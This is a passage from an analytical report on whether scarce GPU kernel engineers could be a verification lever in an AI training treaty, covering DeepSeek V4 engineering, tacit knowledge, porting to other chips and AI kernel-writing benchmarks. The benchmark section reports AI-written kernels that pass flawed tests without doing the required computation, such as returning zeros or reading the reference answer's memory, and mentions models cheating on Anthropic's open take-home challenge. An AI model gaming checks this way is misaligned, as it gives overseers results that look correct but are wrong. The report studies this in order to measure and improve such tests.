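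Rao also saw the number of people who could build and manage infrastructure growing, while he compared finding a top researcher to looking for the basketball player LeBron James. On this account, infrastructure engineers were easier to find than top researchers.

When Heath asked how many people could conceive and build a whole frontier model, Luan said he would trust fewer than 150 with a giant budget of computing power to do so. He added that about 500 more would be extremely valuable on a project led by some of those 150, and agreed that the total was probably below 1,000.

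An excellent kernel engineer who had never led a training run would not be among Luan's 150 but might be among the 500, since Luan mentions the person who makes a model run fast among those whose work affects everyone else's. He did not divide the 500 by type of work. Both figures are impressions from people with positions to fill, and Luan was explaining why high pay for such people is rational.

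### Demand and pay

Feinberg describes "voracious demand" for kernel development and similar performance work at every frontier laboratory, and in many projects within each. People from OpenAI and Anthropic publicly agreed with an earlier post in which he recommended this work as a career.

The demand for kernel engineers comes mostly from research. When a team changes a model's architecture, usually no existing kernel runs the new design efficiently, so someone has to write one. More experiments therefore create more kernel work, and a laboratory can be short of kernel engineers even while their number is rising.

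Gregg, a specialist in data-centre performance, describes leaving a position as an Intel fellow for OpenAI in *Why I joined OpenAI* (2026). During the interviews, Gregg was due to speak with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. This is a single case and Gregg is a prominent engineer, but few companies involve the chief executive in filling a position they consider easy to fill.

The highest reported pay went to top AI researchers rather than systems engineers. TBPN Digest's *The AI talent arms race is just getting started* (2025), a summary of an investor's argument, mentions signing bonuses of $100 million for these researchers. By then Meta was reportedly assembling a research laboratory of only about 50 people. A company that limits itself to 50 people has reason to pay each of them a great deal, however many qualified candidates there are.

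Rao gives one example from GPU programming. A former employee of Nervana, Rao's earlier company, had moved to OpenAI, where every answer from a model ran through that person's code. Rao imagined someone adding up the savings and getting $4 billion.

That figure is an offhand estimate of the value of one engineer's work, and Rao did not mention the engineer's pay. The savings also come from running finished models for very many users, so a violator that trained one model in secret would miss out on most of them. A covert training project would therefore need the best GPU programmers less than the high demand for them at companies with hundreds of millions of customers suggests.

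### How long it takes to learn

Luan thinks people can learn to work at the frontier quickly. He said that some of the best people in the field had started only three or four years earlier, and that newcomers from physics or quantitative finance make a large difference very fast. He was talking about AI research in general, and he said this depends on the newcomers having a few colleagues who have already learned from earlier training runs. A secret project might not have such colleagues.

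Feinberg is similarly encouraging about kernel work, which he says is very open for people to specialise in. He invited readers of his post to work through by hand the exercises in the textbook by Austin and colleagues, implement a transformer and send him a video. The first response came within about a week, and a couple of applicants were going through the hiring process at the time of the interview.

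These exercises test whether someone can work out the size and speed of a model and will persist with tedious details. They are much easier than writing DeepEP. Feinberg's offer shows that a frontier laboratory will take people who still have much to learn, but not how long that learning takes. He also suggests that candidates improve vLLM or SGLang, two public software packages for running language models, which is closer to real practice. He would consider such work an extremely positive sign. People can therefore acquire and prove some of the skill without working at a laboratory.

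Plenty of teaching material is free. Finn explains DeepEP-style kernels step by step. In *Making GPUs Actually Fast*, two employees of the trading firm Jane Street teach how to find bottlenecks in training and write custom kernels. DeepSeek recommends DeepGEMM for learning to optimise kernels because it has only a few core functions.

New programming tools also make kernels easier to write. Feinberg gives the example of ThunderKittens, which lets a programmer write a kernel with a few functions instead of a lot of low-level code. DeepSeek used the language TileLang to replace most of the hundreds of small operations in V4 with combined kernels, and reports that this took minimal effort.

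Experience from other fields also carries over. Gregg previously worked on data-centre performance in general. Together AI, a cloud company with its own kernel team, says that FlashAttention, a widely used attention kernel, made attention two to three times faster by applying long-established ideas from database systems about where data sits in memory. The company is describing the work of its own employees, but its account fits the problem, because much kernel work consists of moving data less often.

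Being a good programmer is not enough. In January 2026, a forum user pointed to Anthropic's original take-home hiring test in performance engineering, which the company had put online (myahio (2026), in *Anthropic's original take home assignment open sourced*). One commenter, who described themselves as good at their job, said the test reminded them how little they knew.

Databricks provides better evidence that inexperience is expensive. When it released its model DBRX in 2024, it said the training run cost $10 million. But its chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, later told Newcomer in *DATABRICKS CEO ALI GHODSI* that the company had spent about $20 million on the cluster, of which only $4 million paid for the run that produced DBRX. The other $16 million or so went on false starts, downtime and other mistakes of inexperience.

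Databricks already had expertise, having bought MosaicML, Rao's company, for $1.3 billion in 2023, but it still spent five times as much on the cluster as the successful run needed. That factor is larger than the slowdown V3 would have had without overlap and FP8. Part of the $16 million presumably paid for experiments that any laboratory would have to run, and some of the mistakes may have been research mistakes. But if even half of it was avoidable, people who have already worked on a large training run could save a newcomer as much as clever kernels would.

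The second premise therefore holds only in a narrow form. Many people can write fast GPU code, and more are learning. Fewer have made it work on thousands of GPUs during a real training run, because learning to do that requires access to such a cluster. A state that has the cluster can provide that experience, though some runs will fail in the process.

### One job or two

The fourth premise, that these people are not the research scientists, has some support from both engineers and researchers. In OpenAI's *Discovering the minutiae of backend systems*, an infrastructure engineer describes days spent investigating problems that researchers report, such as a job running slower than it did the day before or a machine crashing under a certain amount of network traffic. The engineer also writes checks that keep faulty hardware out of the clusters. This work helps researchers but doesn't require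 an opinion about which architecture to train.

Even an excellent AI researcher can lack the engineering skills to step in for a missing kernel engineer. Wei argues in *AI research is a max-performance domain* that a researcher can be world-class while being good at only one part of the job. Wei knows a top AI researcher who would probably fail a basic coding interview.

Feinberg explains why the reverse move is also difficult. In a software project, a planner can usually set out every step in advance because each will work if someone carries it out. In research, any step may fail and make the steps that depend on it impossible. Researchers have to judge an idea's chances before trying it, and they need to know the earlier literature well enough to recognise what is new. Both skills take years to learn, often during a doctorate.

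Yet Feinberg also says nobody on his team can do only one of the two jobs. The people who design the recipe for a Gemini model are equally responsible for keeping training stable and the run going. His team develops methods for distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, and has rebuilt the software for this three or four times. He says one rewrite, which took about four months, led to a dramatically better understanding of how distillation improves with scale.

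Engineering changed the architecture of Flash 2.0 itself. Google wanted to make the model a mixture of experts but needed it to answer very quickly, and expert parallelism would have added a communication delay at every layer. A member of Feinberg's team and several colleagues proposed using pipeline parallelism instead while the model reads the user's prompt. Each layer's experts could then stay on one or a few chips, and data could move between layers during other computation. Feinberg had once tried the technique on a dense model and abandoned it because it brought no benefit. For the mixture of experts, it made the response time acceptable, and Google adopted the new architecture.

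DeepSeek's four-node limit in V3 was a similar compromise between model and network. Two parts of V4 show in more detail how much model designers and systems engineers may need to know about each other's work.

### Fitting an optimiser to divided memory

AdamW, the most common optimiser, updates each parameter using only that parameter's own gradient and running averages, so engineers can split a weight matrix anywhere and store the pieces on different GPUs. ZeRO, the method DeepSeek used to save memory in V3, normally relies on this.

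For most of V4's parameters, DeepSeek switched to an optimiser called Muon, because the model learned faster and training was more stable. Muon works on a whole matrix at once. Let M be the averaged gradient for one weight matrix. Mathematicians can write any matrix as

M = UΣVᵀ

where U and V represent directions and Σ contains the singular values, which measure how strongly M acts in each direction. Muon replaces all the singular values with 1 and uses UVᵀ for the update, so that a few strong directions do not dominate.

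Dividing M among GPUs would give the wrong answer. If its two rows are (1, 0) and (1, 1), Muon turns them into (0.89, −0.45) and (0.45, 0.89), which are perpendicular and have length 1. A GPU that held only the first row would leave it at (1, 0), because it would not have the second row to compare it with.

DeepSeek's software approximates UVᵀ with ten rounds of matrix multiplication. It first scales M so that no singular value is larger than 1. Each round then changes every singular value s to

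as + bs³ + cs⁵

The first eight rounds use a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315. These make very small values grow about 3.4-fold per round, but values near 1 do not settle there, and a value of exactly 1 would fall to 0.70. The last two rounds therefore use a = 2, b = −1.5 and c = 0.5, which take 0.70 to 0.97 and then to 1.00.

DeepSeek's optimiser needed whole matrices, but its memory system was designed to cut them up, so DeepSeek gave each GPU entire matrices. For the parts of the model outside the experts, an algorithm assigns matrices of different sizes so that each GPU has roughly the same load and at most five matrices. The software then pads every GPU's share to the size of the largest, which usually takes less than 10 percent extra memory.

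This works only up to a certain number of GPUs. Beyond that limit, additional groups of GPUs repeat the same Muon calculation instead of dividing it further, which wastes some computation but reduces the total memory needed. The experts' matrices were easier to divide because V4 has many of them, all the same size. DeepSeek lined them up and divided them evenly among all the GPUs without splitting any.

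Muon also made it possible to reduce network traffic. DeepSeek found that Muon's ten rounds remained stable with BF16 multiplications, so its engineers could send the experts' gradients between GPUs in BF16, which halved the data. The usual method adds gradients in stages as they travel between GPUs, and rounding errors would have accumulated if those sums were in BF16. In V4, each GPU instead collects all the contributions to its share of the gradients and adds them in FP32.

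Research scientists choose the optimiser, and infrastructure engineers decide how memory is laid out. In this case the new optimiser made the old layout unusable, but its numerical behaviour allowed a more efficient data transfer. Somebody who knew only one subject would have missed at least part of the solution, though two specialists who talked to each other every day could have found it as well as one person who knew both.

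### Making a training run repeatable

During training, the loss sometimes jumps suddenly. To find out why, researchers would like to repeat the steps that led to the spike and change one thing at a time. On GPUs, they usually can't repeat those steps exactly, because the same calculation can give slightly different results each time.

Rounding can make the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. If a format can store only multiples of 0.0625 near 1,000, adding 0.03 to 1,000 twice leaves 1,000, but adding the two small numbers first gives 0.06, and the total rounds up to 1,000.0625. Many kernels split a sum among the GPU's streaming multiprocessors (SMs) and let each SM add its part to a shared total when it finishes, so the order depends on which SMs finish first.

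DeepSeek rewrote several kernels for V4 so that operations happen in the same order every time. In the backward pass of the attention layers, each SM now stores its partial sums separately, and the GPU adds them up in a fixed order. In expert parallelism, several GPUs could compete for positions in the same memory on a receiving GPU, so DeepSeek gave them separate areas and determined the order of the tokens beforehand.

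One difficulty came from V4's new connections between layers, which involve a multiplication whose output is only 24 numbers wide. For very small batches, that is too little work to keep the GPU busy unless several of its processors (SMs) split each sum. DeepSeek's kernel saves each part separately, and a second kernel adds the parts in a fixed order.

DeepSeek went further and made a token's result identical wherever the token appears in a batch. NVIDIA's standard matrix library could not guarantee this, so DeepSeek replaced it throughout with DeepGEMM. In most situations it also gave up a common technique for speeding up small multiplications, and had to recover the lost speed with other optimisations.

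These kernels make training runs exactly repeatable, so a researcher can trace a loss spike to its numerical cause and improve the model's design, and an engineer can find faulty hardware or software. Writing the kernels required very detailed knowledge of the GPU, even though part of their purpose was to answer research questions.

The two examples show that a laboratory needs both kinds of knowledge in close contact, but they don't show whether the same people have both. The treaty argument requires only that some indispensable engineers would be missing from a list of research scientists.

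### What the credits show about roles

DeepSeek's published credits make it hard to list its systems engineers. Like the V3 report, *DeepSeek-V4* puts scientists and engineers into one group, "Research & Engineering". That group has 270 names in alphabetical order, and business and compliance staff are listed separately. NVIDIA's paper on 4-bit training has separate lists for numerics and software, but some names appear in both.

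Fourteen people wrote the four public libraries. All of them are among the 270, making up about 5 percent of the group, and none is among the ten people whom DeepSeek marks as having left. Not all fourteen are purely infrastructure engineers, because one of DualPipe's three developers is the company's founder, who presumably also has a say in what DeepSeek trains. An outsider cannot tell from the list whether the other 256 people include dozens more infrastructure engineers or only a few.

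## What published code passes on and what stays with people

Fourteen people wrote DeepSeek's four public libraries, which anyone can download. The third premise is that people who download the code do not gain all the skill that went into writing it, because part of that skill is tacit.

Explicit knowledge is knowledge that someone has put into words, equations, drawings or code that a stranger can use. Tacit knowledge comes from doing the work, often next to someone who has done it before. DeepSeek's rule of moving FP8 sums to higher precision every 128 products is explicit. The hunch that a slightly high loss might come from the way a chip adds numbers was tacit, at least until DeepSeek wrote about the fault.

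### The nuclear comparison

The best-known argument of this kind concerns nuclear weapons. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi drew on the history of weapons programmes and interviews with designers. The basic physics had been public for decades, and the weapons laboratories had drawings and large computer programs. But the programs only approximated an explosion, so designers had to judge when to trust them. They learned that judgment by working with older designers and comparing their predictions with test results.

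The early history of the atomic bomb also suggests that documents are not enough. The Soviet Union had a description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, and Britain had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, but both took longer than the Manhattan Project to reach a first test.

MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if design work stopped and the designers retired without successors, nuclear weapons would be "uninvented" in an important but qualified sense. The documents would survive, but a state that wanted the weapons again would have to rediscover part of the knowledge. Even a test ban could cause some loss of knowledge, because designers would no longer find out when their judgement was wrong.

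Large training runs resemble weapons design in that they are expensive, few organisations carry them out, and nobody can rehearse one at full size. Databricks, for example, spent far more on false starts and other mistakes than on the final DBRX run.

GPU code, however, is much easier to pass on than a bomb design. A weapon drawing is useless until machinists and explosives experts build the weapon, and their skills are also partly tacit. A downloaded kernel is an exact copy of the original and runs at the same speed on the same chip. It is also easier to test. An engineer can run it on sample data, compare the output with that of a slow, simple version, and time both within minutes, whereas the United States has not carried out a nuclear explosive test since 1992.

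These advantages shrink when the chip or the network changes. A test that takes minutes also cannot reproduce a fault that appears once in several weeks on thousands of GPUs.

### What DeepSeek released

DeepSeek described its methods in December 2024 and published much of the code, including FlashMLA, DeepEP, DeepGEMM and DualPipe, in the last week of February 2025. It added MegaMoE to DeepGEMM in April 2026, alongside the release of V4.

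These are components, but the program that combined them to train V3 is still private. Tao and colleagues ran into this gap when they compared how MoE models add up their experts' results. V3's public code for running the model multiplies the combined output of the chosen experts by 2.5, but the equations in the technical report describe a plain normalised sum. Without the training code, outsiders cannot be sure which rule DeepSeek used in pre-training.

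DeepSeek also did not announce the release of some of its work on chips other than NVIDIA's. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the company tested MegaMoE's method on both NVIDIA's chips and Huawei's Ascend chips, but the version it describes as open is written in CUDA. A developer with only Huawei chips would therefore have to write their own code to use the method.

### Who reused the code, and how fast

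Outsiders could run V4 and train it further on the day it came out. LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* describes how the developers of SGLang and Miles prepared for the release. SGLang is public software for running language models, and Miles is a companion system for reinforcement learning. The post has 13 authors and thanks 12 other people by name.

SGLang reused a lot of public code, including FlashMLA for attention, DeepEP for moving tokens, and MegaMoE, but its developers still had to make the parts work together. For instance, MegaMoE requires the experts' weights in a different layout from the one used with DeepEP, so the developers found a way for both to read a single copy in GPU memory.

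Miles needed more new work because V4's architecture was new and the team had to rebuild most of its training operations. The team adapted attention kernels that another open project had written for GLM-5, a different Chinese model. It also had to find the fragile calculations. In one sum across GPUs, BF16 rounding favoured the largest contributions, so the team switched that sum to FP32. It froze several parts of the model that made training unstable, and gave up 10 to 15 percent of throughput to make some operations repeatable. After these changes, scores rose steadily in a test of the smaller V4 model on 32 GPUs.

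"Same day" exaggerates how quickly the developers did this work. LMSYS thanks DeepSeek for its "Day-0 collaboration", so the developers presumably had some information or code before the public did. A secret project could not count on such help. Reinforcement learning on 32 GPUs is also much easier to set up than pre-training on thousands.

Mixture-of-Kittens, the single-kernel MoE system for NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks, is a clearer case of outsiders surpassing DeepSeek's published code. Sul and five colleagues say that Cursor now trains with it on tens of thousands of GPUs, in place of its earlier DeepEP-based software. They released the code, and NVIDIA's model-training library, NeMo AutoModel, can already use it to run MoE layers, so developers can benefit from the work without knowing how it was done.

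| DeepSeek's release | Outside work that followed | Time after release | People named |
|---|---|---|---|
| DualPipe, February 2025 | Sea AI Lab's version without the second copy of the parameters | A day or two | 4 |
| DeepEP, February 2025 | Tencent's speedup of up to 30 percent | About two months | None |
| DeepEP, February 2025 | UCCL-EP, a portable library | Ten months | 12 |
| DeepEP, February 2025 | Mixture-of-Kittens | 19 months | 6 |
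| MegaMoE, April 2026 | Support in SGLang | Same day | 25 |

The table shows the time between publications, which does not measure how long the work took. The teams may have started well after DeepSeek's release, and some of the people named may have contributed little code.

### A training system built mainly by one person

The Allen Institute's new MoE training software, released as part of Olmo-core, is better evidence of how much labour a complete system requires. According to the October 2026 report, which has eleven authors, Tianhua Tao led the project and did the core design, programming, experiments and analysis. One colleague contributed broadly to the software, and three others had built the older code beneath it. The rest mostly gave advice, feedback or management support. The team also used AI tools for some of the programming.

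The software trained a 1.2-trillion-parameter model on 512 B300 GPUs at 858 TFLOP/s per GPU. That is 38 percent of the chip's 16-bit peak, almost the same as V3's 39 percent. Both systems did much of their arithmetic in 8 bits.

The comparison somewhat favors Olmo-core. DeepSeek's figure is based on the speed of its real training system, while Olmo-core's comes from a benchmark that sent tokens to experts at random, which keeps the load even. With a smaller model, switching from random to learned routing reduced the speed from 841 to 768 TFLOP/s. Olmo-core's tokens also stayed within one node, unlike V3's. For a short run of a 2.38-trillion-parameter model, whose expert groups spanned several nodes, the team used the second version of DeepEP instead of its own transfer code. That run reached 689 TFLOP/s.

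Even with these qualifications, a very small team came close to the efficiency that made DeepSeek famous, less than two years after V3. It had newer chips and could study several public systems, but it did not have V3's training code.

Some published ideas took too much work to copy. The team tried to write its own training kernel in the style of MegaMoE. A usable version needed a backward pass, signalling between GPUs, reusable memory and a way to send data between nodes, all designed to work together. The prototype spread through several layers of the software before it could train anything, and the team abandoned it.

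It also gave up on CUDA Graphs, a method of recording a series of kernel launches so that the CPU does not have to issue each one again. A recording always uses the same memory addresses, so replaying it in a pipeline could overwrite activations that an earlier micro-batch still needs. NVIDIA had already published a solution that makes a separate recording for each layer and micro-batch. It reported a speedup of about 10 percent for roughly 7 gigabytes of extra memory. Tao and colleagues understood the solution well enough to explain it in their report, but they lacked a version that fitted their own software and was worth maintaining. In both cases the obstacle was labour more than secrecy, and a state with money can hire more engineers.

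### TileLang and the skill needed to write a kernel

Researchers usually write a model in PyTorch, a standard programming framework, as a series of simple operations. Each operation may start its own kernel, which reads numbers from the GPU's main memory and writes the results back. A fused kernel combines several operations and keeps the intermediate results on the chip, so the GPU spends less time reading and writing main memory.

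To write a fused kernel in CUDA, a programmer has to decide what each thread does, where each number is stored and when threads wait for one another. TileLang, the language DeepSeek used for most of V4's fused kernels, lets the programmer describe the work as operations on tiles, which are blocks of a matrix. The compiler, which translates the program for the chip, works out many of those details.

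To do this safely, the compiler has to prove facts about memory addresses. Suppose thread t in block b starts reading at position 128b + 4t. This position is always divisible by four, so the thread can load four neighbouring numbers with one instruction. The compiler must also check that threads do not read past the end of a matrix or overwrite a number before another thread has used it. DeepSeek connected TileLang to Z3, a program that proves or disproves logical statements, to handle harder cases. This adds only a few seconds to the translation.

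DeepSeek made two other changes that save kernel writers trouble. TileLang now generates the code that checks a kernel's inputs before each launch, which cut the checking time from tens or hundreds of microseconds to less than one. TileLang also avoids fast but inaccurate arithmetic unless the programmer asks for it. With the right settings, a TileLang kernel's results can match those of a handwritten CUDA kernel bit for bit, which makes errors easier to find.

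A researcher with a new kind of attention can therefore test it at reasonable speed without first becoming a CUDA expert. DeepSeek says it used TileLang this way for quick prototypes. The shared language also helps outsiders. Miles could adapt another project's TileLang kernels to V4 because the code was short enough to change and served a similar enough purpose.

But somebody still has to write the compiler, and DeepSeek's engineers did some of that work with the TileLang community. The released MegaMoE kernel is written in CUDA. High-level code can also need expert attention when the workload changes. SGLang's developers found that a TileLang kernel for V4's new layer connections could slow down text generation when serving only a few users at a time, because it gave the GPU too little parallel work. They had to split the kernel's sums across more parts of the chip. Tools like TileLang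 reduce the number of people who need low-level skill and give everyone who uses the compiler the benefit of the remaining experts' work.

### Moving to another chip

Code written for one chip may run slowly on another, give wrong answers, or not run at all. Huang (2026) describes one person's attempt to run the smaller V4 model on AMD's older MI250 chip in *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a*. SGLang's first version for AMD supported only newer chips. Huang had to change how the software was built, replace kernels and find a substitute for 4-bit matrix arithmetic, which the MI250 lacks. The replacement kernels for generating text unpack the 4-bit weights and multiply them as 8-bit integers.

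An early version generated about 60 tokens a second, but its answers were wrong. One stage of the experts' calculation returned only zeros. After Huang replaced it, the output of the next stage was still very different from the correct result. Huang examined patterns in the output and found that the kernel returned blocks of 16 rows in the wrong order: 0, 2, 4, 6, 1, 3, 5, 7. Rearranging the weights once, when the model loaded, solved the problem.

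The first correct version generated about 15 tokens a second. Huang then changed how the chips shared the work and how they added up their results, and by August the system was generating about 74. The report also lists ten approaches that failed, including converting the weights to 8 bits in advance, which doubled the data to read and slowed one step.

Quick tests missed some errors. The kernels needed a scale for each small group of weights, and one bug applied these scales in the wrong order. Artificial test data with identical scales would have hidden it. In another case, several processors read attention values that belonged to the first processor. The old kernel had this bug too, so a new kernel that matched it exactly would also have been wrong. Kernels are easier to test than weapons, but the tester still has to know what the correct result is.

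Huang's work shows that one skilled person can move a large model to an unsupported chip within about five months of its release. Huang ran the model on a single server but did not train it. Training would also have required a backward pass, an optimiser and fast data transfers among many servers.

Meta's effort to train on AMD chips was much larger. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) lists 58 authors, 46 from Meta and 12 from AMD. They worked mainly on recommendation models, used to choose posts and advertisements, and compared AMD's MI350X with NVIDIA's B200. The two chips have similar peak speeds, and AMD's tools translate most CUDA code automatically. But the translated code was often slow because the original had been tuned for NVIDIA's chips for years.

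One example was how a kernel counted errors. NVIDIA's version let thousands of threads add to the same counter in memory. The MI350X has eight separate compute chips in one package, and they have to coordinate each of these additions. Meta's engineers had each group of 1,024 threads add up its own counts first and send only the total. In a typical job, this cut additions to the shared counter from about a million to about a thousand, and the kernel became up to 4.3 times as fast.

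AMD's communication library was initially half as fast as NVIDIA's. One of its protocols sent data in 128-byte pieces, which AMD's cache had to split in two. Engineers designed 64-byte packets instead, which doubled the speed of two common kinds of transfer. After this and other changes, the library came within 10 to 15 percent of the speed of NVIDIA's. Across ten production models running on 8 to 128 GPUs, the AMD chips averaged 101 percent of the speed of NVIDIA's B200s, with individual models ranging from 82 to 130 percent.

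Zhang and colleagues also turned part of the tuning skill into a formula. The best way to divide a matrix multiplication depends on its shape and on the chip's caches, and engineers used to find it by timing many options. The team's program, Origami, estimates each option's time from the chip's specifications and chooses one within microseconds. Its choices run, on average, at 93 percent of the speed of the best options found by exhaustive testing. The team has contributed its improvements to public software, so the next developer to train on AMD chips should need fewer people.

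The kind of chip a violator has hidden therefore matters for a treaty. A project with common NVIDIA chips could start from tested public code, but one with Huawei chips or a mixture of older chips would need more engineers, whom inspectors might be more likely to notice.

### Tuning for one cluster

The best settings depend on the network and the model, even when the chip stays the same, so earlier MoE systems written for slower networks did badly on the 72-GPU racks. In Meta's cluster, the best number of connection queues also varied by type of transfer. All-to-all exchanges ran faster with one, while transfers that pass data around a ring needed four.

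Tao and colleagues had a similar experience with two-batch overlap, a technique that splits each batch in half and transfers tokens for one half while the GPU processes the other. In their test on four GPUs, perfect overlap would have raised throughput by up to 17 percent. The actual gain was 1 percent, partly because the transfers took about twice as long in total as before.

Engineers can learn about this problem from published work, but they still have to measure the effect on their own machines, and those measurements can be misleading. When Tao and colleagues compared their transfer code with DeepEP, the matrix multiplications appeared to run faster with their own. But one version had realistic weights and the other had whatever numbers were left in memory. With identical weights, the advantage disappeared. In a separate test on one GPU, filling the weights with zeros made the same multiplication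 take 39 percent less time, perhaps because the chip used less power. Most people probably used to learn about this mistake by making it, but an engineer who has read the report can now avoid it.

### Finding faults in long runs

Faults that appear only at scale are the hardest to learn about from code. Meta's engineers ran into several on the AMD chips, including silent data corruption, in which a chip produces a wrong number without crashing. This happens more often in runs that use more chips.

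They responded with a check that repeats a training step and compares the results. If the results differ, the check compares the answers from all eight GPUs in the server, and the GPU whose answer differs from all the others is probably faulty. The software then removes the whole server from use. When Meta ran the same check on new servers before training, the check found more than twice as many cases of corruption as the manufacturer's tool did. The rate of training failures has fallen to less than half its peak and is still falling toward the rate on Meta's NVIDIA machines.

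The method is now public, but knowing how often to run it and which other causes to rule out first still depends on having operated a large cluster. Sometimes even the people who built the system cannot find the cause of a slowdown. Tao and colleagues launched one configuration three times with identical settings and measured 855, 781 and 740 TFLOP/s per GPU. They suspected a problem in the computing environment but never identified it.

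The usual warning signs can fail too. MoE training includes a penalty for sending too many tokens to the same experts. Tao and colleagues found that a router can learn to reduce the penalty while the load becomes less even, so an engineer who watched only the penalty would think the balance was improving.

The first half of the third premise is therefore weaker for GPU engineering than for nuclear weapons. Public code provides most of the speed on common NVIDIA chips, and outsiders can use it without help from the people who wrote it. A secret project would still need engineers to fit the parts together, adapt them to its cluster and find out why a run has gone wrong. Olmo-core suggests that a handful may be enough for the software, although its tests used at most 512 GPUs. Such a small group would be easy to hide among a country's other programmers, but the project might struggle to replace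 its members if inspectors identified them.

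## How far AI systems can now do this work

A secret project that lost one of its few engineers would not need to recruit another if an AI system could take over the work. The third premise of the treaty argument depends on the assumption that software tools cannot yet do that. Kernel writing is a hard test of this assumption because it is very well suited to automation, since a program can check and time each attempt without an expert to judge it.

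In automated systems, a language model writes a kernel, and a test program compiles it, runs it on sample data, checks the results and times it. The model then uses the error messages or timings to revise its code, and the cycle repeats. AI companies can also use the test result as the reward in reinforcement learning. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, and is harder to apply elsewhere.

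### The first benchmarks

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could write faster replacements for 250 pieces of PyTorch model code. Reasoning models did best, but even they matched PyTorch's speed in fewer than 20 percent of cases.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, got much larger speedups from similar models in the same month. Its *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) describes an agent that worked in a loop, running eight attempts at a time. Each new attempt started from an earlier version, chosen based on its speed, and most models made 300 attempts per task. OpenAI's o3-mini made the code 1.81 times as fast on average, compared with 1.05 times for the best results from the original study. Three older models from that study together also reached 1.81 times in METR's loop, so most of the improvement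 came from the loop and better prompts.

The tasks were fairly easy because they all started from untuned PyTorch code, ran on one GPU and did not involve training. METR's agents could not adapt FlashAttention 2, an expert-written kernel, to new requirements. METR estimated that frontier laboratories spent about five engineer-years making each new architecture run efficiently, roughly 100,000 times the resources its agents used.

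But the agents were cheap enough that optimising a task with o3-mini paid for itself once the code had run for about 27 hours on an H100. A human engineer often costs thousands of dollars per kernel, so small projects had mostly not hired one.

### Wrong kernels that pass the test

The loop works only if the test distinguishes correct kernels from wrong ones. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) found in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* that KernelBench's test sometimes failed to do this.

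One of its tasks is softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. Each list in the task has 393,216 entries, so a typical share is about 0.0000025. The test accepts any 16-bit result within 0.01 of the correct one, so a kernel that returns only zeros passes. Four of the 60 tasks that Agarwal and colleagues examined had this flaw.

Two of the researchers' own kernels benefited from it. One divided each list into 384 sections and applied softmax to each, so the shares added up to 384 instead of 1. It appeared to be 1.74 times as fast as the standard code, and the researchers considered it their best result for two days. Another wrote only 0.3 percent of its output and had a measured speedup of 283 times. The researchers investigated it only because the chip's memory could not work that fast.

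Neither kernel triggered the benchmark's check for cheating, which looks for forbidden calls to existing libraries. Better tests measure the error relative to the size of the correct answer or check that softmax outputs add up to 1. If a company used the original test as a training reward, the model would learn to write more kernels that skip the required computation.

A flawed test can also let a system obtain the correct answer without computing it. METR discarded one suspiciously fast solution that had probably received the block of memory where the reference code had just stored the correct result. Manifund's *kernelbench an independent benchmark for ai automated gpu kernel engineering*, a funding proposal, describes a separate benchmark whose developer has disqualified several impressive results for this kind of behaviour after audits.

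Very short tasks also make the timing less informative. One original KernelBench task replaced negative numbers with zero and took 0.013 milliseconds, too short to show how well a kernel used the chip's memory. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, a revision of the benchmark, made that task about 530 times as long.

Agarwal and colleagues made ten measurement errors over 19 experiments, by their own count. Two of these hid real speedups. For example, the researchers had given some kernels random weights that differed from the reference code's, which made correct results look wrong. Running a known-good handwritten kernel through the whole test exposed four of the ten errors. A project that relied on AI-written kernels would still need someone to think of such checks.

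### Anthropic's hiring test

Benchmarks rarely compare AI models with people applying to do the same work. Anthropic can make this comparison because it has given applicants for its performance engineering team a take-home test since early 2024. Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* describes the test and how Anthropic's own Claude models did on it up to January 2026.

Applicants write code for a simulator of an imaginary chip that resembles Google's AI chips. The chip can carry out several instructions in one clock cycle and apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and it has a small, fast memory that the programmer must manage. The original version also had several cores. Applicants start with a slow program that follows paths through a tree one step at a time and try to make it finish in fewer cycles. The test requires no knowledge of AI because most performance engineers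 had not worked on deep learning.

More than 1,000 people have completed the test, and Anthropic has hired dozens of them. Several of its best performance engineers came straight from undergraduate study. In late 2023 the company was short of performance engineers, but a single Twitter post by Hume attracted more promising candidates than it could interview. This also weakens the second premise, since many people without experience in AI training could evidently learn the work on the job.

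Applicants originally had four hours and could use AI tools. By May 2025, more than half of them would have scored better by handing the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost all applicants within the time limit. Hume wrote a second version that started where Opus 4 began to struggle, and cut the limit to two hours because four were hard to schedule.

Claude Opus 4.5 reached the pass mark for the second version in under an hour. It then stopped at what looked like a limit on memory speed, as most applicants did. When Hume told it how few cycles were possible, it found a way around the limit. After two hours it matched the result of the best applicant, who had used Claude 4 heavily. The hint mattered because it revealed that a better solution existed, which an engineer on a real project often does not know.

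Hume also ran the models in a setup that gave them more computing power. Fewer cycles are better.

| Model and conditions | Clock cycles |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, many hours | 2,164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, ordinary session (about the best applicant's two-hour result) | 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, two hours with more computing power | 1,579 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 11.5 hours with more computing power | 1,487 |
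| Claude Opus 4.5, many hours in an improved setup | 1,363 |

In January 2026, the fastest human solution without a time limit was still substantially better than any of these. Anthropic has released stronger models since, so the human lead may have disappeared.

Anthropic (2026) uploaded the original test as an open challenge, and two days later added warnings about language models cheating and notes on how to verify a solution.

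Hume had trouble finding a replacement test. One candidate came from a difficult kernel optimisation at Anthropic that involved rearranging data in a chip's registers. Opus 4.5 solved it when given more time to think, and Hume suspects that the model could draw on many engineers' published work on similar problems. Hume eventually chose puzzles with a tiny and very unusual instruction set. People still did better on these, but the puzzles resemble the job less than the old test did.

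### What a faster kernel is worth

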